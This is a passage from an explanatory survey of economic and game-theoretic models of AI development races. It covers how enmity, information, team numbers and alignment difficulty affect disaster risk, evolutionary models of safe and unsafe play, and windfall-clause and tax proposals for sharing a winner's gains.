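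Adding teams raises the risk more when it also shrinks each loser's share relative to the winner's, so comparisons between races with different numbers of teams need care. If five teams share a fixed prize and each loser gets half as much as the winner, enmity is 0.5 and the winner gets a third of the total. If the winner always keeps two-thirds and the losers split the rest equally, each of the four losers gets a twelfth and enmity is 0.875. With no information and a μ of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 77% under this second rule, compared with 60% if enmity stays at 0.5.

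A loser's share of money can also differ from its share of the payoff. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft that borrows the 2013 rules, treats enmity as the fraction by which the losers' consumption falls short of the winner's. It mostly uses values between 0.2 and 0.3, partly because Japan's income per person had reached about 77% of the American level by 1980, 35 years after its defeat. One country's recovery is weak evidence about an AI race. Even if the figure were right, it would overstate enmity as the 2013 model defines it, because Currie's teams value extra consumption less as they grow richer. At the model's starting level of wealth, a loser with 30% less consumption than the winner has a payoff only about 6% lower, which would be an enmity of 0.06 in the 2013 model.

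Enmity greater than 1 can represent hostility but not prize shares, because a loser can't receive less than none of the prize. At that level, a team hates its rival enough to prefer a disaster to the rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility and set it aside. Extending their no-information formula to an enmity of 2 would raise the risk for two teams from 50% to 75% when μ is 1. With public information, raising enmity above 1 would make no difference, because the second team already gives up all its safety when enmity reaches 1. The leader can then choose a safety level equal to its lead without any danger of losing.

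How e is interpreted also affects what might reduce the risk. A contract could lower e if it comes from the division of the prize, but if it comes from distrust, the remedies are those Armstrong and colleagues list, such as building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They add that cooperating teams could agree to take more care than in equilibrium, especially when μ is low.

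### When more teams make the race safer

Adding teams always increases the danger in the no-information and public cases, unless the risk in the no-information case is already zero and stays there. Private information is different when μ is high. These are the results for a μ of 4:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
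| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |

With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the private-information risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. A team of a given capability takes less care when it has more rivals, but the winner is also likely to be more capable, and more capable teams take more care. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the lower risk to this second effect.

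With two teams, a team needs a capability of 1.5 to choose total safety, and the winner falls short of that level 14% of the time. With five teams, it needs a capability of 3, and the winner falls short 24% of the time. Some risk of disaster is therefore more common with five teams, but the winner tends to fall short by less, and the average chance of disaster in those cases drops from a third to a sixth.

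At the same settings, adding teams lowers the risk only until there are three or four, when it is about 3%. The risk then rises to 6% with six teams and 34% with ten. At an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five instead raises the risk from 8.3% to 33.3%.

In most cases, Armstrong and colleagues favour encouraging groups to merge. They don't recommend splitting teams up, which they say would help only in very specific situations, and the divided teams would somehow have to forget one another's capabilities.

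### Information and risk

Armstrong and colleagues write in their summary that, surprisingly, the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. They call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a harm that comes from true information.

The formulas support the narrower claim that ignorance of all capabilities is never more dangerous than private or public information. Private information, where each team knows only its own capability, is sometimes more dangerous than public information, where every team knows all capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public information. With the same teams and enmity, public information is more dangerous when μ is greater than about 1.7. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally dangerous until μ reaches 1, after which public information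 is more dangerous.

With private information, a team takes risks if its own capability is low. The winner's capability is low only if every team's is, which becomes very unlikely as μ rises. With public information, a leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, however capable both are. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, doubling μ from 4 to 8 cuts the risk to a quarter under private information but only roughly halves it under public information.

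Private information is especially harmful when teams hardly care who wins. With two teams and a μ of 1, lowering enmity to 0.1 reduces the risk to about 10% under public information, but only to 39% under private information. As enmity approaches zero, the risk under private information approaches a third, not zero. When no team knows who is ahead, even mild competition keeps weak teams careless because the teams' scores are close together. A team that took noticeably more care would often lose to a weaker rival that takes less, and that rival would then endanger everyone.

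Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They also warn that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust needed for an agreement. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* later found that public information is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive.

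### Capability and alignment difficulty

The value of μ represents one sense of alignment difficulty: how much speed a team gains by skimping on safety. Total safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 1, that point equals the gap between the most and least capable teams possible, so a team with no capability that takes no precautions could tie with a perfectly careful team of maximum capability. If μ is 4, the point is only a quarter of that gap. A low μ therefore means that alignment is hard in this sense, and when μ is nearly zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take almost no precautions.

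μ also reflects how productive safety work is. Suppose total safety took two points off a team's score instead of one. Dividing every score by two would leave the teams in the same order, so this race is equivalent to the original with μ cut in half. Reducing μ from 4 to 2 raises the risk for two teams with private information and an enmity of 0.5 from 4.7% to 18.8%.

The model has no separate parameter for how likely catastrophe is. A team that takes no precautions always causes a disaster, and one that takes every precaution never does. But someone who thinks alignment is hard may mean that even a careful project would probably fail. Suppose that every project had an extra 20% chance of failure that no precautions could reduce. This would make disaster more likely and shrink all the payoffs by a fifth, but, as in the earlier two-team example, the teams' choice of safety would not change.

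Making AI built without precautions safer can make the race more dangerous. Take two teams with no information, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, whose AI works half the time in the original model. Now suppose that an AI built with no precautions works a quarter of the time, and that the chance of success rises evenly from there to 100% at total safety. Giving up the same amount of speed now reduces the risk by less, so the teams choose a safety level of only one-sixth. The AI works 37.5% of the time, which is worse than before, although the technology is safer at every level of precaution below the maximum. If an AI built with no precautions worked half the time, the teams would take none, and the chance of success would return to 50%. Further improvements in the technology would make the race safer than in the original model. Currie finds a similar U-shaped pattern, in which people are least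 likely to survive when AI is moderately dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change μ much, since the technology largely determines it. They suggest steering research towards kinds of AI for which taking risks speeds up development only a little.

### Testing the assumptions

The 2013 model counts only the winner's safety. In a real race, several teams might run dangerous tests before any finishes. When *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* counts the loser's safety too, the teams become less careful, because part of the benefit of each team's precautions then comes only when its rival wins, an outcome the team values less. With two teams, an enmity of 1, a μ of 1 and no information, giving both teams' safety equal weight lowers safety from 50% to 25%.

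Safety in the model also has no drawback except that it slows a team down. A team with no rivals would therefore choose total safety, so every disaster is a result of competition. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures move more slowly and also take a separate reduction in their payoff, which gives a team a reason to skimp on safety even when it isn't worried about being overtaken. A failure in that model also harms only the developer responsible.

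Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, questioned the trade-off between safety and competitiveness. Customers might reward careful companies, and many AI researchers might care about safety for its own sake. AI designed to work closely with people over long periods might need to be safe to be useful. If precautions helped a team compete, the race could raise safety instead of lowering it. Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and most useful for testing assumptions and inspiring better models.

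Each team makes a single choice, so it can't slow down after a near miss or offer to be careful for as long as its rival is. The ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe is only an informal account of how teams might reach the equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms choose their speed at every date and can pause.

Finally, all the teams are equally hostile. Armstrong and colleagues note that a more detailed model could vary this. Doing so would matter in the public-information case, because the leader's safety level depends on whether a rival wants to overtake it, and therefore on the rival's enmity rather than its own. A well-meaning leader with a hostile rival close behind can be more dangerous than a hostile leader with a well-meaning rival. For example, if a leader with an enmity of 0.1 is 0.3 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.9, it chooses a safety level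 of 33%. If the enmities are swapped, it chooses total safety.

The rival that limits the leader's safety need not be in second place. For example, a second team that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.3 would let the leader choose total safety, but a third team that is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1 would try to overtake unless the leader cut its safety to 40%.

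## Races run over many rounds, 2019 to 2022

In a race that runs over many rounds, teams can respond to their rivals' choices and sell early products long before anyone finishes. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts modeled such a race in *To regulate or not*, published as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2020. By 2022 they and others had extended the model to cover fines, rewards, safety agreements and networks of competitors.

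### The rules of the repeated race

Two teams race to complete W steps. The first to finish wins a prize, B, and teams that finish together split it equally. In every round before that, the teams share a smaller benefit, b, in proportion to their speed. This benefit comes from selling the products they have built so far.

In each round, a team plays either safe or unsafe. Safe play subtracts c from the team's payoff and moves it forward one step. Unsafe play subtracts nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1, so a team that always plays unsafe needs only W/s rounds. If that team wins or ties, it has a probability p of losing everything it has earned. A team that plays unsafe half the time faces half that risk.

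The model compares average payoffs per round. Suppose that the prize is worth 10,000 and takes 100 steps, the round benefit is 4, safety costs 1, unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast and p is 0.6. The average payoffs are then:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe team | 61.0 | 30.8 |

Two safe teams each get half the prize, or 50 per round, plus half the round benefit, minus a safety cost of 1. An unsafe team with a safe rival finishes in two-thirds of the time and wins the whole prize, which is worth 152.4 per round, but it has only a 40% chance of keeping this. A team earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but two unsafe teams earn less than two safe ones.

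### Imitation in place of calculation

Earlier models assumed that teams work out their best reply to their rivals. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study natural selection, assumes only that teams copy whoever is doing well.

The model has a population of 100 teams that race each other in pairs. Each team uses one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means playing safe in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move. From time to time, one team compares its average payoff with that of another team chosen at random. It adopts the other's strategy with probability

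1/(1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much more the other team earns and β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. When β is 0.1, a team copies another that earns 10 more per round 73% of the time, and one that earns 10 less 27% of the time. Occasionally a team tries a strategy that nobody else is using, which then either takes over the population or dies out. The model's prediction is the share of time that the population spends on each strategy.

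In a large population, the strategy that earns more when half the teams use each is more likely to replace the other than to be replaced by it. Economists call this strategy risk-dominant. With the payoffs in the table, safe teams in an evenly divided population would average 25.8 and unsafe teams 45.9, so unsafe play would spread.

Imitation reasonably describes a market where many firms compete repeatedly and copy successful rivals. It describes a single race to superintelligence less well, because the losers might never get another race in which to use what they learned.

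### When the prize is near

If the prize is large and only a few steps away, it dwarfs the round benefits and the cost of safety, and both drop out of the calculation. Measured in units of B/W, the payoffs become:

- Two safe teams receive 1/2 each.
- Two unsafe teams receive (1 − p)s/2 each.
- An unsafe team with a safe rival receives (1 − p)s, and the rival receives nothing.

Safe play is better for the teams collectively if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s/2, or

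p > 1 − 1/s

Safe play spreads if it earns more in an evenly divided population, which requires 1/2 + 0 to be greater than (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2. This gives

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When s is 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, the teams earn more on average if they all take the risk. Between the thresholds, the teams face a dilemma because they would do better if all were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. Above 0.78, safe play spreads without regulation.

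A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds. If unsafe play were three times as fast, the thresholds would be 0.67 and 0.89. Unsafe play would then spread at higher levels of risk, but the dilemma would cover a narrower range of risk because finishing early counts for more in the model.

Teams that calculated their best replies would behave slightly differently from teams that imitated one another. Everyone playing unsafe is always a Nash equilibrium here, since a safe team with an unsafe rival gets nothing. Everyone playing safe is also an equilibrium when p is greater than 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 when s is 1.5. When p is between 0.67 and 0.78, teams that trusted one another could stay safe, although imitation would tend to lead them away from safe play.

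Conditional safety does not help when the prize is near, because an unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round and keeps it. The conditional team loses the whole prize even though it speeds up from the second round on. Catching unsafe teams doesn't help either if they lose only that round's benefit, which is tiny compared with the prize. To change behaviour, a regulator would have to affect the prize or the speed advantage.

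Adding teams widens the dilemma. With N teams, the lower threshold stays the same, but the upper one becomes

1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N))

With five teams and s = 1.5, safe play spreads only if p is above 0.94. A larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe team, and a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones.

These thresholds assume that a setback harms only the unsafe team. *To regulate or not* also considers setbacks that destroy some or all of a safe rival's payoff, and finds the same thresholds when the prize is near. They stay the same because the prize is winner-take-all, so a safe team that has lost the race has almost no payoff left to destroy.

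The model also assumes that if an unsafe winner suffers a setback, the prize disappears rather than going to its rival. If the safe team could then finish the race and claim the prize, its payoff against an unsafe rival would be p instead of zero. With the other payoffs unchanged, the upper threshold would fall from 0.78 to 0.54.

### Sharing the prize with the loser

*To regulate or not* gives the loser no part of the final prize, but a calculation from its published payoffs shows what sharing would do. Suppose that the loser receives a fixed share q, the winner keeps 1 − q, and a setback destroys both shares. A safe team with an unsafe rival now receives (1 − p)qs, and the rival receives (1 − p)(1 − q)s. Teams that tie still split the prize equally. Safe play spreads if

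1/2 + (1 − p)qs > (1 − p)(1 − q)s + (1 − p)s/2

which simplifies to

p > 1 − 1/(s(3 − 4q))

Sharing the prize leaves the lower threshold at 1 − 1/s, because that threshold compares only races that end in a tie. When s is 1.5, giving the loser a quarter of the prize lowers the upper threshold from 0.78 to 0.67. Raising the loser's share from a quarter to half makes the two prizes equal, which lowers the upper threshold by three times as much, to 0.33, and eliminates the dilemma.

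The result changes if the loser's share is safe from the winner's setback, as it might be if someone put the money aside before the race. The safe team then receives qs whether or not its rival fails, and the condition becomes

p > 1 − (1 + 2qs)/(s(3 − 2q))

The table compares the upper thresholds under the two assumptions when s is 1.5:

| Loser's share | If a setback destroys both shares | If the loser's share is protected |
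|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.17 |

A protected share removes the dilemma at 40% instead of 50%. It is more effective because a careful team no longer depends on its rival avoiding a setback. But protection is possible only if the setback is private, since a catastrophe that destroyed everyone's wealth would also destroy the money put aside.

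Dividing the prize in proportion to speed works less well than splitting it equally. An unsafe team would get 60% and a safe rival 40%, and the dilemma would run from 0.33 to 0.52 if a setback destroyed both shares. The safe team's share would shrink further if unsafe play became faster.

### When the prize is distant

A prize of 10,000 that takes a million steps to reach is worth only 0.01 per round, compared with a round benefit of 4. The teams then compete mainly for the round benefits, which are already shared. A safe team with an unsafe rival still gets 40% of the market, and a conditionally safe team has plenty of time to respond.

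Two safe teams earn b/2 − c each per round, and two unsafe teams earn (1 − p)b/2. If nobody catches the unsafe teams, safe play is collectively better when p is greater than 2c/b, whatever the value of s. The thresholds for the same settings as before are:

| | Near prize | Distant prize, private setback | Distant prize, shared setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe play is collectively better above | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
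| Always-safe play spreads above | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Conditionally safe play spreads above | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the prize is distant and setbacks are private, conditional safety spreads by imitation at any risk p above 0.25, although the teams would earn more by taking risks until p reaches 0.50. *To regulate or not* therefore recommends encouraging teams to take more risks when p is between 0.25 and 0.50.

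This recommendation depends on treating disaster as a private setback to the winner. A conditional team with an unsafe rival copies the rival from the second round on and receives the same share of the market. The rival's early lead means it finishes first, so the published payoffs apply the risk only to the rival, and the conditional team gets the benefits of unsafe play without the danger. If the setback destroyed both teams' payoffs, conditional safety would spread only above 0.50, and the range of excessive caution would disappear. The advice to promote risk-taking therefore doesn't apply to a shared catastrophe.

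The results also depend on which strategies the modeller allows. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a strategy that earlier models often omitted, in which a team starts unsafe and then copies its rival.

At these settings, a prize 2,500 steps away is worth as much per round as the market. Real teams can't measure this distance, so they must act on their estimates of it. *To regulate or not* warns that talk about how close developers are to human-level AI could strongly affect the race.

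### Over-regulation

Below the lower threshold, forcing teams to be safe reduces their average payoff. When the prize is near and p is 0.2, two unsafe teams earn about 60 each per round, and two safe teams about 50. When the prize is distant and p is 0.1, the figures are 1.8 and 1. In the distant case, an inspector who caught unsafe teams half the time would make always-safe play spread at any level of risk, including levels at which teams would earn more without inspection.

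*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examined penalties and rewards in the same kind of race. Punishment could slow unsafe teams, but under other conditions it reduced innovation. In several scenarios, rewarding safe teams sped up development while keeping it safe.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes a way to avoid punishing useful risks. Teams can choose to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and only those that sign and then violate it face sanctions. In the model, this leads to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-term scenario, whether the other teams or an institution impose the sanctions. A regulator would not need to know whether p was above or below the threshold before offering such an agreement.

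The case against regulating low-risk races depends on two choices about what to count. One is to average payoffs per round, which makes the same prize worth 50% more if it arrives in two-thirds of the time. Averaging makes sense if finishing early lets a team start another race or brings benefits to users sooner. If the teams cared only about their total winnings from one race with a near prize, unsafe play would never be collectively better. The lower threshold would fall to zero, and the upper one would be 0.67 for any s.

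The other choice is to define social welfare as the average payoff of the teams, which leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose that a disaster in a race between two unsafe teams also costs the public H, counted per round in the same way as the prize. For a near prize, the lower threshold becomes

(1 − 1/s)/(1 + H/B)

If the public's loss is nine times the prize, the threshold falls from 33% to 3.3%. A level of risk that seems acceptable when the danger is a minor product failure could therefore be far too high when the danger is a disaster that kills people outside the race.

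### Teams with different links and influence

In the original model, any team can race against any other and copy it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* instead places teams on networks, where each team races against and copies only its neighbours. Its simulations use two strategies, always safe and always unsafe.

Placing teams on a square grid, where each had the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. The results changed on networks where a few teams, called hubs, had many links and most had few. These networks had 1,000 teams with an average of four links each. When the prize was near, unsafe play fell across much of the dilemma, especially on networks where a team's neighbours tended to be linked to each other. It fell most when p was near the top of the range, and little or not at all near the bottom.

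The payoffs may explain why hubs favour safety. Suppose p is 0.5, s is 1.5 and the prize is near. An unsafe hub earns 0.75 (in the same units as before) from each race against a safe neighbour, but its success leads neighbours to copy it. Once they are unsafe too, it earns only 0.375 from each race. A safe hub whose neighbours are also safe earns 0.5 from each race, so it does better than an unsafe hub that has been copied. Because the safe hub runs many races, its total payoff is high enough to attract imitators.

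The researchers then made some of the hubs permanently safe. In the dilemma, this sharply increased safe play among the other teams. Making less-connected teams permanently safe had a smaller effect, and giving the safe hubs extra money or speed added very little. In a population where every team could race every other, making a tenth of the teams permanently safe also had little effect.

When the prize was distant, however, hubs tended to prefer unsafe play, even in some cases where safe play would have been better for everyone. But making only the largest hub, one team in a thousand, permanently safe made the whole population safe in most simulations. This also happened when the risk was low and the teams would have earned more by being unsafe, so a regulator who targeted the hubs could easily cause the over-regulation described earlier.

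All these network effects nearly vanished when the researchers divided each team's payoff by its number of links. Hubs are influential in the model because they take part in many separate races, each with its own prize, and add up their winnings. This could describe a large company that competes in dozens of markets, but not a single race for one prize, which a team can win only once however many rivals it has.

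## Proposals to share the winner's gains, 2020 to 2021

The earlier models suggest that teams would take more care if the loser received part of the prize. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had published the first AI race model, proposed a contract for sharing the profits of advanced AI. They were mainly concerned about unemployment, inequality and political stability, but other modellers soon asked whether the contract would also make a race safer.

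### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's binding promise to give away part of its profits if advanced AI makes them extraordinarily large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests counting profits as a windfall when they reach about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would sign while such profits were still unlikely, and the money would go to benefit humanity broadly.

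Their illustrative scale works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits within its bracket:

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of those profits given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would give away about 10% of those profits. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company above the first bracket, and they found no company in history that had reached the third. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product.

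O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, estimated what signing would cost. A company that earned $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would owe $488 billion a year. If the company had a 1% chance of earning that much and discounted future costs at 10% a year, signing would cost it about $649 million in 2019. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

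In return, a company might attract customers and researchers, and governments might be less inclined to tax it heavily or seize its assets. These benefits would begin at once, while any large payment would come decades later. The bargain becomes less attractive once a company has a clear prospect of winning, so O'Keefe and colleagues consider the project urgent.

### Payments to rivals and to outsiders

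Whether a clause makes a race safer depends on who receives the money. In the 2013 model, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. Suppose that the winner gives up w and each loser gains v. The prize spread is then e − w − v, and dividing it by what the winner keeps gives the effective enmity:

(e − w − v)/(1 − w)

If e is 1 and all the money goes to outsiders, v is zero and the effective enmity is still 1. The winner gains less by finishing first but also has less to lose in a disaster, and these changes cancel out. Paying the rival works better because the rival then has something to lose as well.

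The following calculations use the 2013 formulas with an enmity of 1, a μ of 1 and no information about capabilities. Each rival receives an equal payment.

| What the winner gives away | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| A quarter, to outsiders | 50% | 80% |
| A quarter, to rivals | 25% | 78% |
| A third, to rivals | 0% | 77% |

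With five teams, each rival receives so little that the payments barely matter, and the winner would have to give away about 76% of the prize to remove the risk. The illustrative scale takes roughly 10% from a company in the third bracket. Even with two teams, giving the rival that share of the prize would lower the risk only to 44%.

Payments to outsiders do reduce risk when losers already receive something. If enmity is 0.5 and the winner gives a quarter of the prize to outsiders, effective enmity falls to 1/3, because the winner's payoff shrinks while the loser's stays the same. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, this lowers the risk from 42% to 30%.

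### Early and late clauses

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* arrives at a more hopeful result by assuming that firms care about where the money goes. It introduces donation enmity, d, which measures how much worse a donation is for a firm than keeping the money. At 0, the firm values the donation as highly as its own profits. At 1, the donation is worth no more to it than a disaster. If the winner gives away a share τ (the Greek letter tau) of the prize, effective enmity becomes

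e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

When d is 1, the firms don't value the donations and the clause has no effect, as in the outsider case above. If e is 1 and the winner gives half the prize to causes that both firms value half as highly as their own profits, the winner loses a quarter of the prize's value and the loser gains a quarter. The effect is the same as paying the rival a quarter of the prize directly.

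The clause in this paper takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a firm cannot stay out and benefit from a safer race while only the others promise to share the prize. The paper assumes that the prize can be divided like money and that the winner keeps its promise.

In the early version, firms decide whether to sign the clause before they know anyone's capability, then learn all the capabilities before choosing their safety levels. They are all in the same position when they sign, so the clause benefits either all of them or none. Two firms could turn out to be almost equally capable, so only a pledge of the whole prize guarantees total safety.

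Firms may still want to make that pledge. In the paper's main example, with two firms, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster without a clause is 23%. Both firms expect to do better by giving away the whole prize as long as donation enmity is below about 0.4. They gain more by signing when the race is more dangerous. With five firms and both μ and enmity at 1, the formulas give each firm an expected payoff without a clause of only 3% of the prize. Each would be better off giving everything to a cause that it valued 4% as much as its own profits.

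In the late version, firms already know who is ahead. The losers always gain from a clause that the leader finds worthwhile, so whether it is adopted depends only on the leader. A leader that would otherwise choose safety level s can gain from a clause that guarantees total safety if donation enmity is below 1/(1 + s). For example, if a leader would choose 50% safety and donation enmity is 0.5, pledging two-thirds of the prize brings the leader to total safety and raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.67. A leader that is far enough ahead to choose total safety anyway has no reason to sign.

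The paper concludes that early pledges are credible because firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned each other's capabilities, but its own formulas cast doubt on this. In the main example, with a donation enmity of 0.4, a full pledge leaves the leader with 0.6. A leader more than 0.3 ahead, which occurs 72% of the time, can expect more than that without the clause. The paper shows that a leader in a close race would often accept some clause, but not that a clear leader would keep a promise to give everything away. An early clause therefore needs a court or some other authority to enforce it.

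A leader might also promise a share of the prize unilaterally. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and know that one is 0.4 ahead. Without a promise, the leader chooses 40% safety and can expect 0.4. If it promises the rival 60% of the prize and the rival believes it, the rival no longer gains by overtaking a perfectly safe leader. The leader can then choose total safety and keep 40% of a prize that is certain to survive. Its expected payoff is still 0.4, while the rival's rises from zero to 0.6. Promising the same share to outsiders would cut the leader's expected payoff by 60% and make the race no safer.

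### Taxes, procurement and intermediate prizes

Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modeled the prize differently in 2020. They treat the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve the full range of problems humans can, as an all-pay contest. Every team in such a contest bears the cost of its research whether or not it wins. With two teams, if team i invests xᵢ, its chance of winning a prize worth 1 is

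aᵢxᵢ/(bᵢ + x₁ + x₂)

Here aᵢ is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and bᵢ measures how difficult the research is. Both teams may fail. Each unit of investment costs the team cᵢ.

The teams try to maximise their chance of winning, not their profit, but each must expect at least to break even. A team can expect to break even only if the two teams' total investment is at most aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ. The team with the higher limit invests up to that limit, so its rival cannot break even and stays out.

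Suppose that a is 0.4 for the stronger team and 0.3 for the weaker one, and that b is 2 and c is 0.05 for both. Their limits are then 6 and 4. The stronger team invests 6 and succeeds 30% of the time, while the weaker team invests nothing. If the stronger team wanted profit instead, it would invest only 2 when alone. The weaker team would then join the race, and the stronger team would end up investing 1.5 and the weaker team 2.5. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that few teams are likely to compete for AGI, but that the number depends partly on what the teams want.

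They recommend several ways for governments to change the contest, including a tax on the winner that would be low if its AGI is friendly to human interests and up to 100% if it is not. In the example, an expected tax of 25% would lower the stronger team's investment from 6 to 4, and one of 75% would stop it from investing. They note that countries would have to coordinate because companies can move profits to tax havens.

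Naudé and Dimitri also propose intermediate prizes for advanced systems that fall short of AGI. If an intermediate prize were worth a quarter as much as the main prize, and the stronger team were equally likely to win either, the team would invest 8 instead of 6 and its chance of building AGI would rise from 30% to 32%. They acknowledge that intermediate prizes make AGI more likely and public control more urgent, but favour them because the higher cost of competing could keep some teams out. These prizes increase effort because a team has to invest to have any chance of winning one, whereas a guaranteed payment to the loser of a Tullock contest reduces effort.

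Governments could award intermediate prizes through public procurement, in which they pay for research and set conditions on the result. They might require developers to limit a system's autonomy or to test it first in a virtual world. A group of governments could also bring rival teams into one project, which Naudé and Dimitri compare to nationalising AGI. Their fourth suggestion is to reform patent law, since the first company with an AGI could otherwise patent large numbers of inventions that the AGI produces.

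*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that this model contains no choice of safety. The model can show that a tax reduces investment, but the claim that less competition would produce a friendlier AGI comes from the 2013 model and from argument.

In the 2013 model, a flat tax spent on outsiders would have no effect on safety when enmity is 1, but a tax that fell as safety rose could increase it substantially. If the winner kept a share of the prize equal to its safety level, such as 60% of the prize for 60% safety, cutting safety would reduce both the chance that the AI works and the share the winner keeps. With no information and a μ of 1, this would double equilibrium safety, lowering the risk from 50% to zero with two teams and from 80% to 60% with five. The tax authority would have to measure how dangerous a system had been even though nothing had gone wrong.

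O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better than a windfall clause overall. But a clause needs the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, and it can distribute money across borders. In their full report, they tentatively recommend replacing the clause with a well-designed and widely accepted global tax if one ever exists.

### Objections and replies

#### Enforcement after a decisive win

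A company that owed money under the clause would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It might defeat legal challenges, bribe officials or threaten judges. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a strong record of enforcement, making the company pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the recipients a stake in it or access to any AI that would help the company in court. They admit that no contract can guarantee that the rule of law survives.

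In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher argues that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for a single year. His figure assumes a much harsher clause than the illustrative one, which would take about $2.3 trillion in a world economy of $100 trillion. Even $2.3 trillion would be an enormous incentive to look for a loophole, but a world that rich might contain states and other companies with the means to fight back.

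A court might also order the company to pay damages rather than keep its promise. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student, recommends that the company promise to issue a special class of shares. Courts are more likely to enforce such a promise directly, because the recipient can't buy those shares elsewhere.

Doubts about enforcement weaken the clause even before anyone wins. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, a μ of 1 and no information, and the winner is supposed to pay its rival a quarter of the prize. The risk falls from 50% to 25% if the teams are certain the winner will pay, but only to 42% if they believe there is a 50% chance of payment.

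#### Hidden profits

To avoid sharing its profits, a company could assign them to a subsidiary, pay them out to shareholders or sell its AI to a company that had not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the clause cover the parent company and everything it owns. They argue that American law already forbids a company from paying dividends with money it owes under a binding contract. Money from the sale of a company's AI would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing from a sale at a fair price.

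These replies apply only to reported profits. A company could reduce those through unnecessary spending, so the illustrative scale always lets it keep at least half of any extra profit. O'Keefe and colleagues expect other ways around the clause to remain.

#### Prizes that money cannot divide

The winner might care less about profit than about military power, political influence or the chance to decide how the technology develops. O'Keefe and colleagues say that their clause shares the profits of advanced AI but leaves control of it in private hands. They treat control as a separate and harder question.

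Sharing money reduces risk less when part of the prize is power that can't be shared. Suppose two teams race with no information, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, and half the prize's value is money and half is power. Splitting the money equally gives the rival only a quarter of the total prize, so the risk falls to 25%. If the prize were all money, an equal split would remove the risk.

#### Weaker incentives

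A company that must give away its largest profits has less reason to pursue them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that such profits are too unlikely to affect decisions much today, and that more innovation is not always better when the public bears many of the risks. A weaker incentive might even help in a race. Under Tullock's formula, if losers get nothing and the winner gives a quarter of the prize to outsiders, every team spends a quarter less. So payments that don't make teams more careful in the 2013 model could still slow them down.

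This benefit is less certain if only some companies sign. Investors might prefer a company that can keep all its profits, which would put the least generous competitor in the lead. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the donations in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on profits. They say a clause may not be worth pursuing if it would unavoidably create perverse incentives.

### Promises by developers

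OpenAI has made two promises that resemble parts of these proposals. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. According to the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years, and the details would be agreed case by case.

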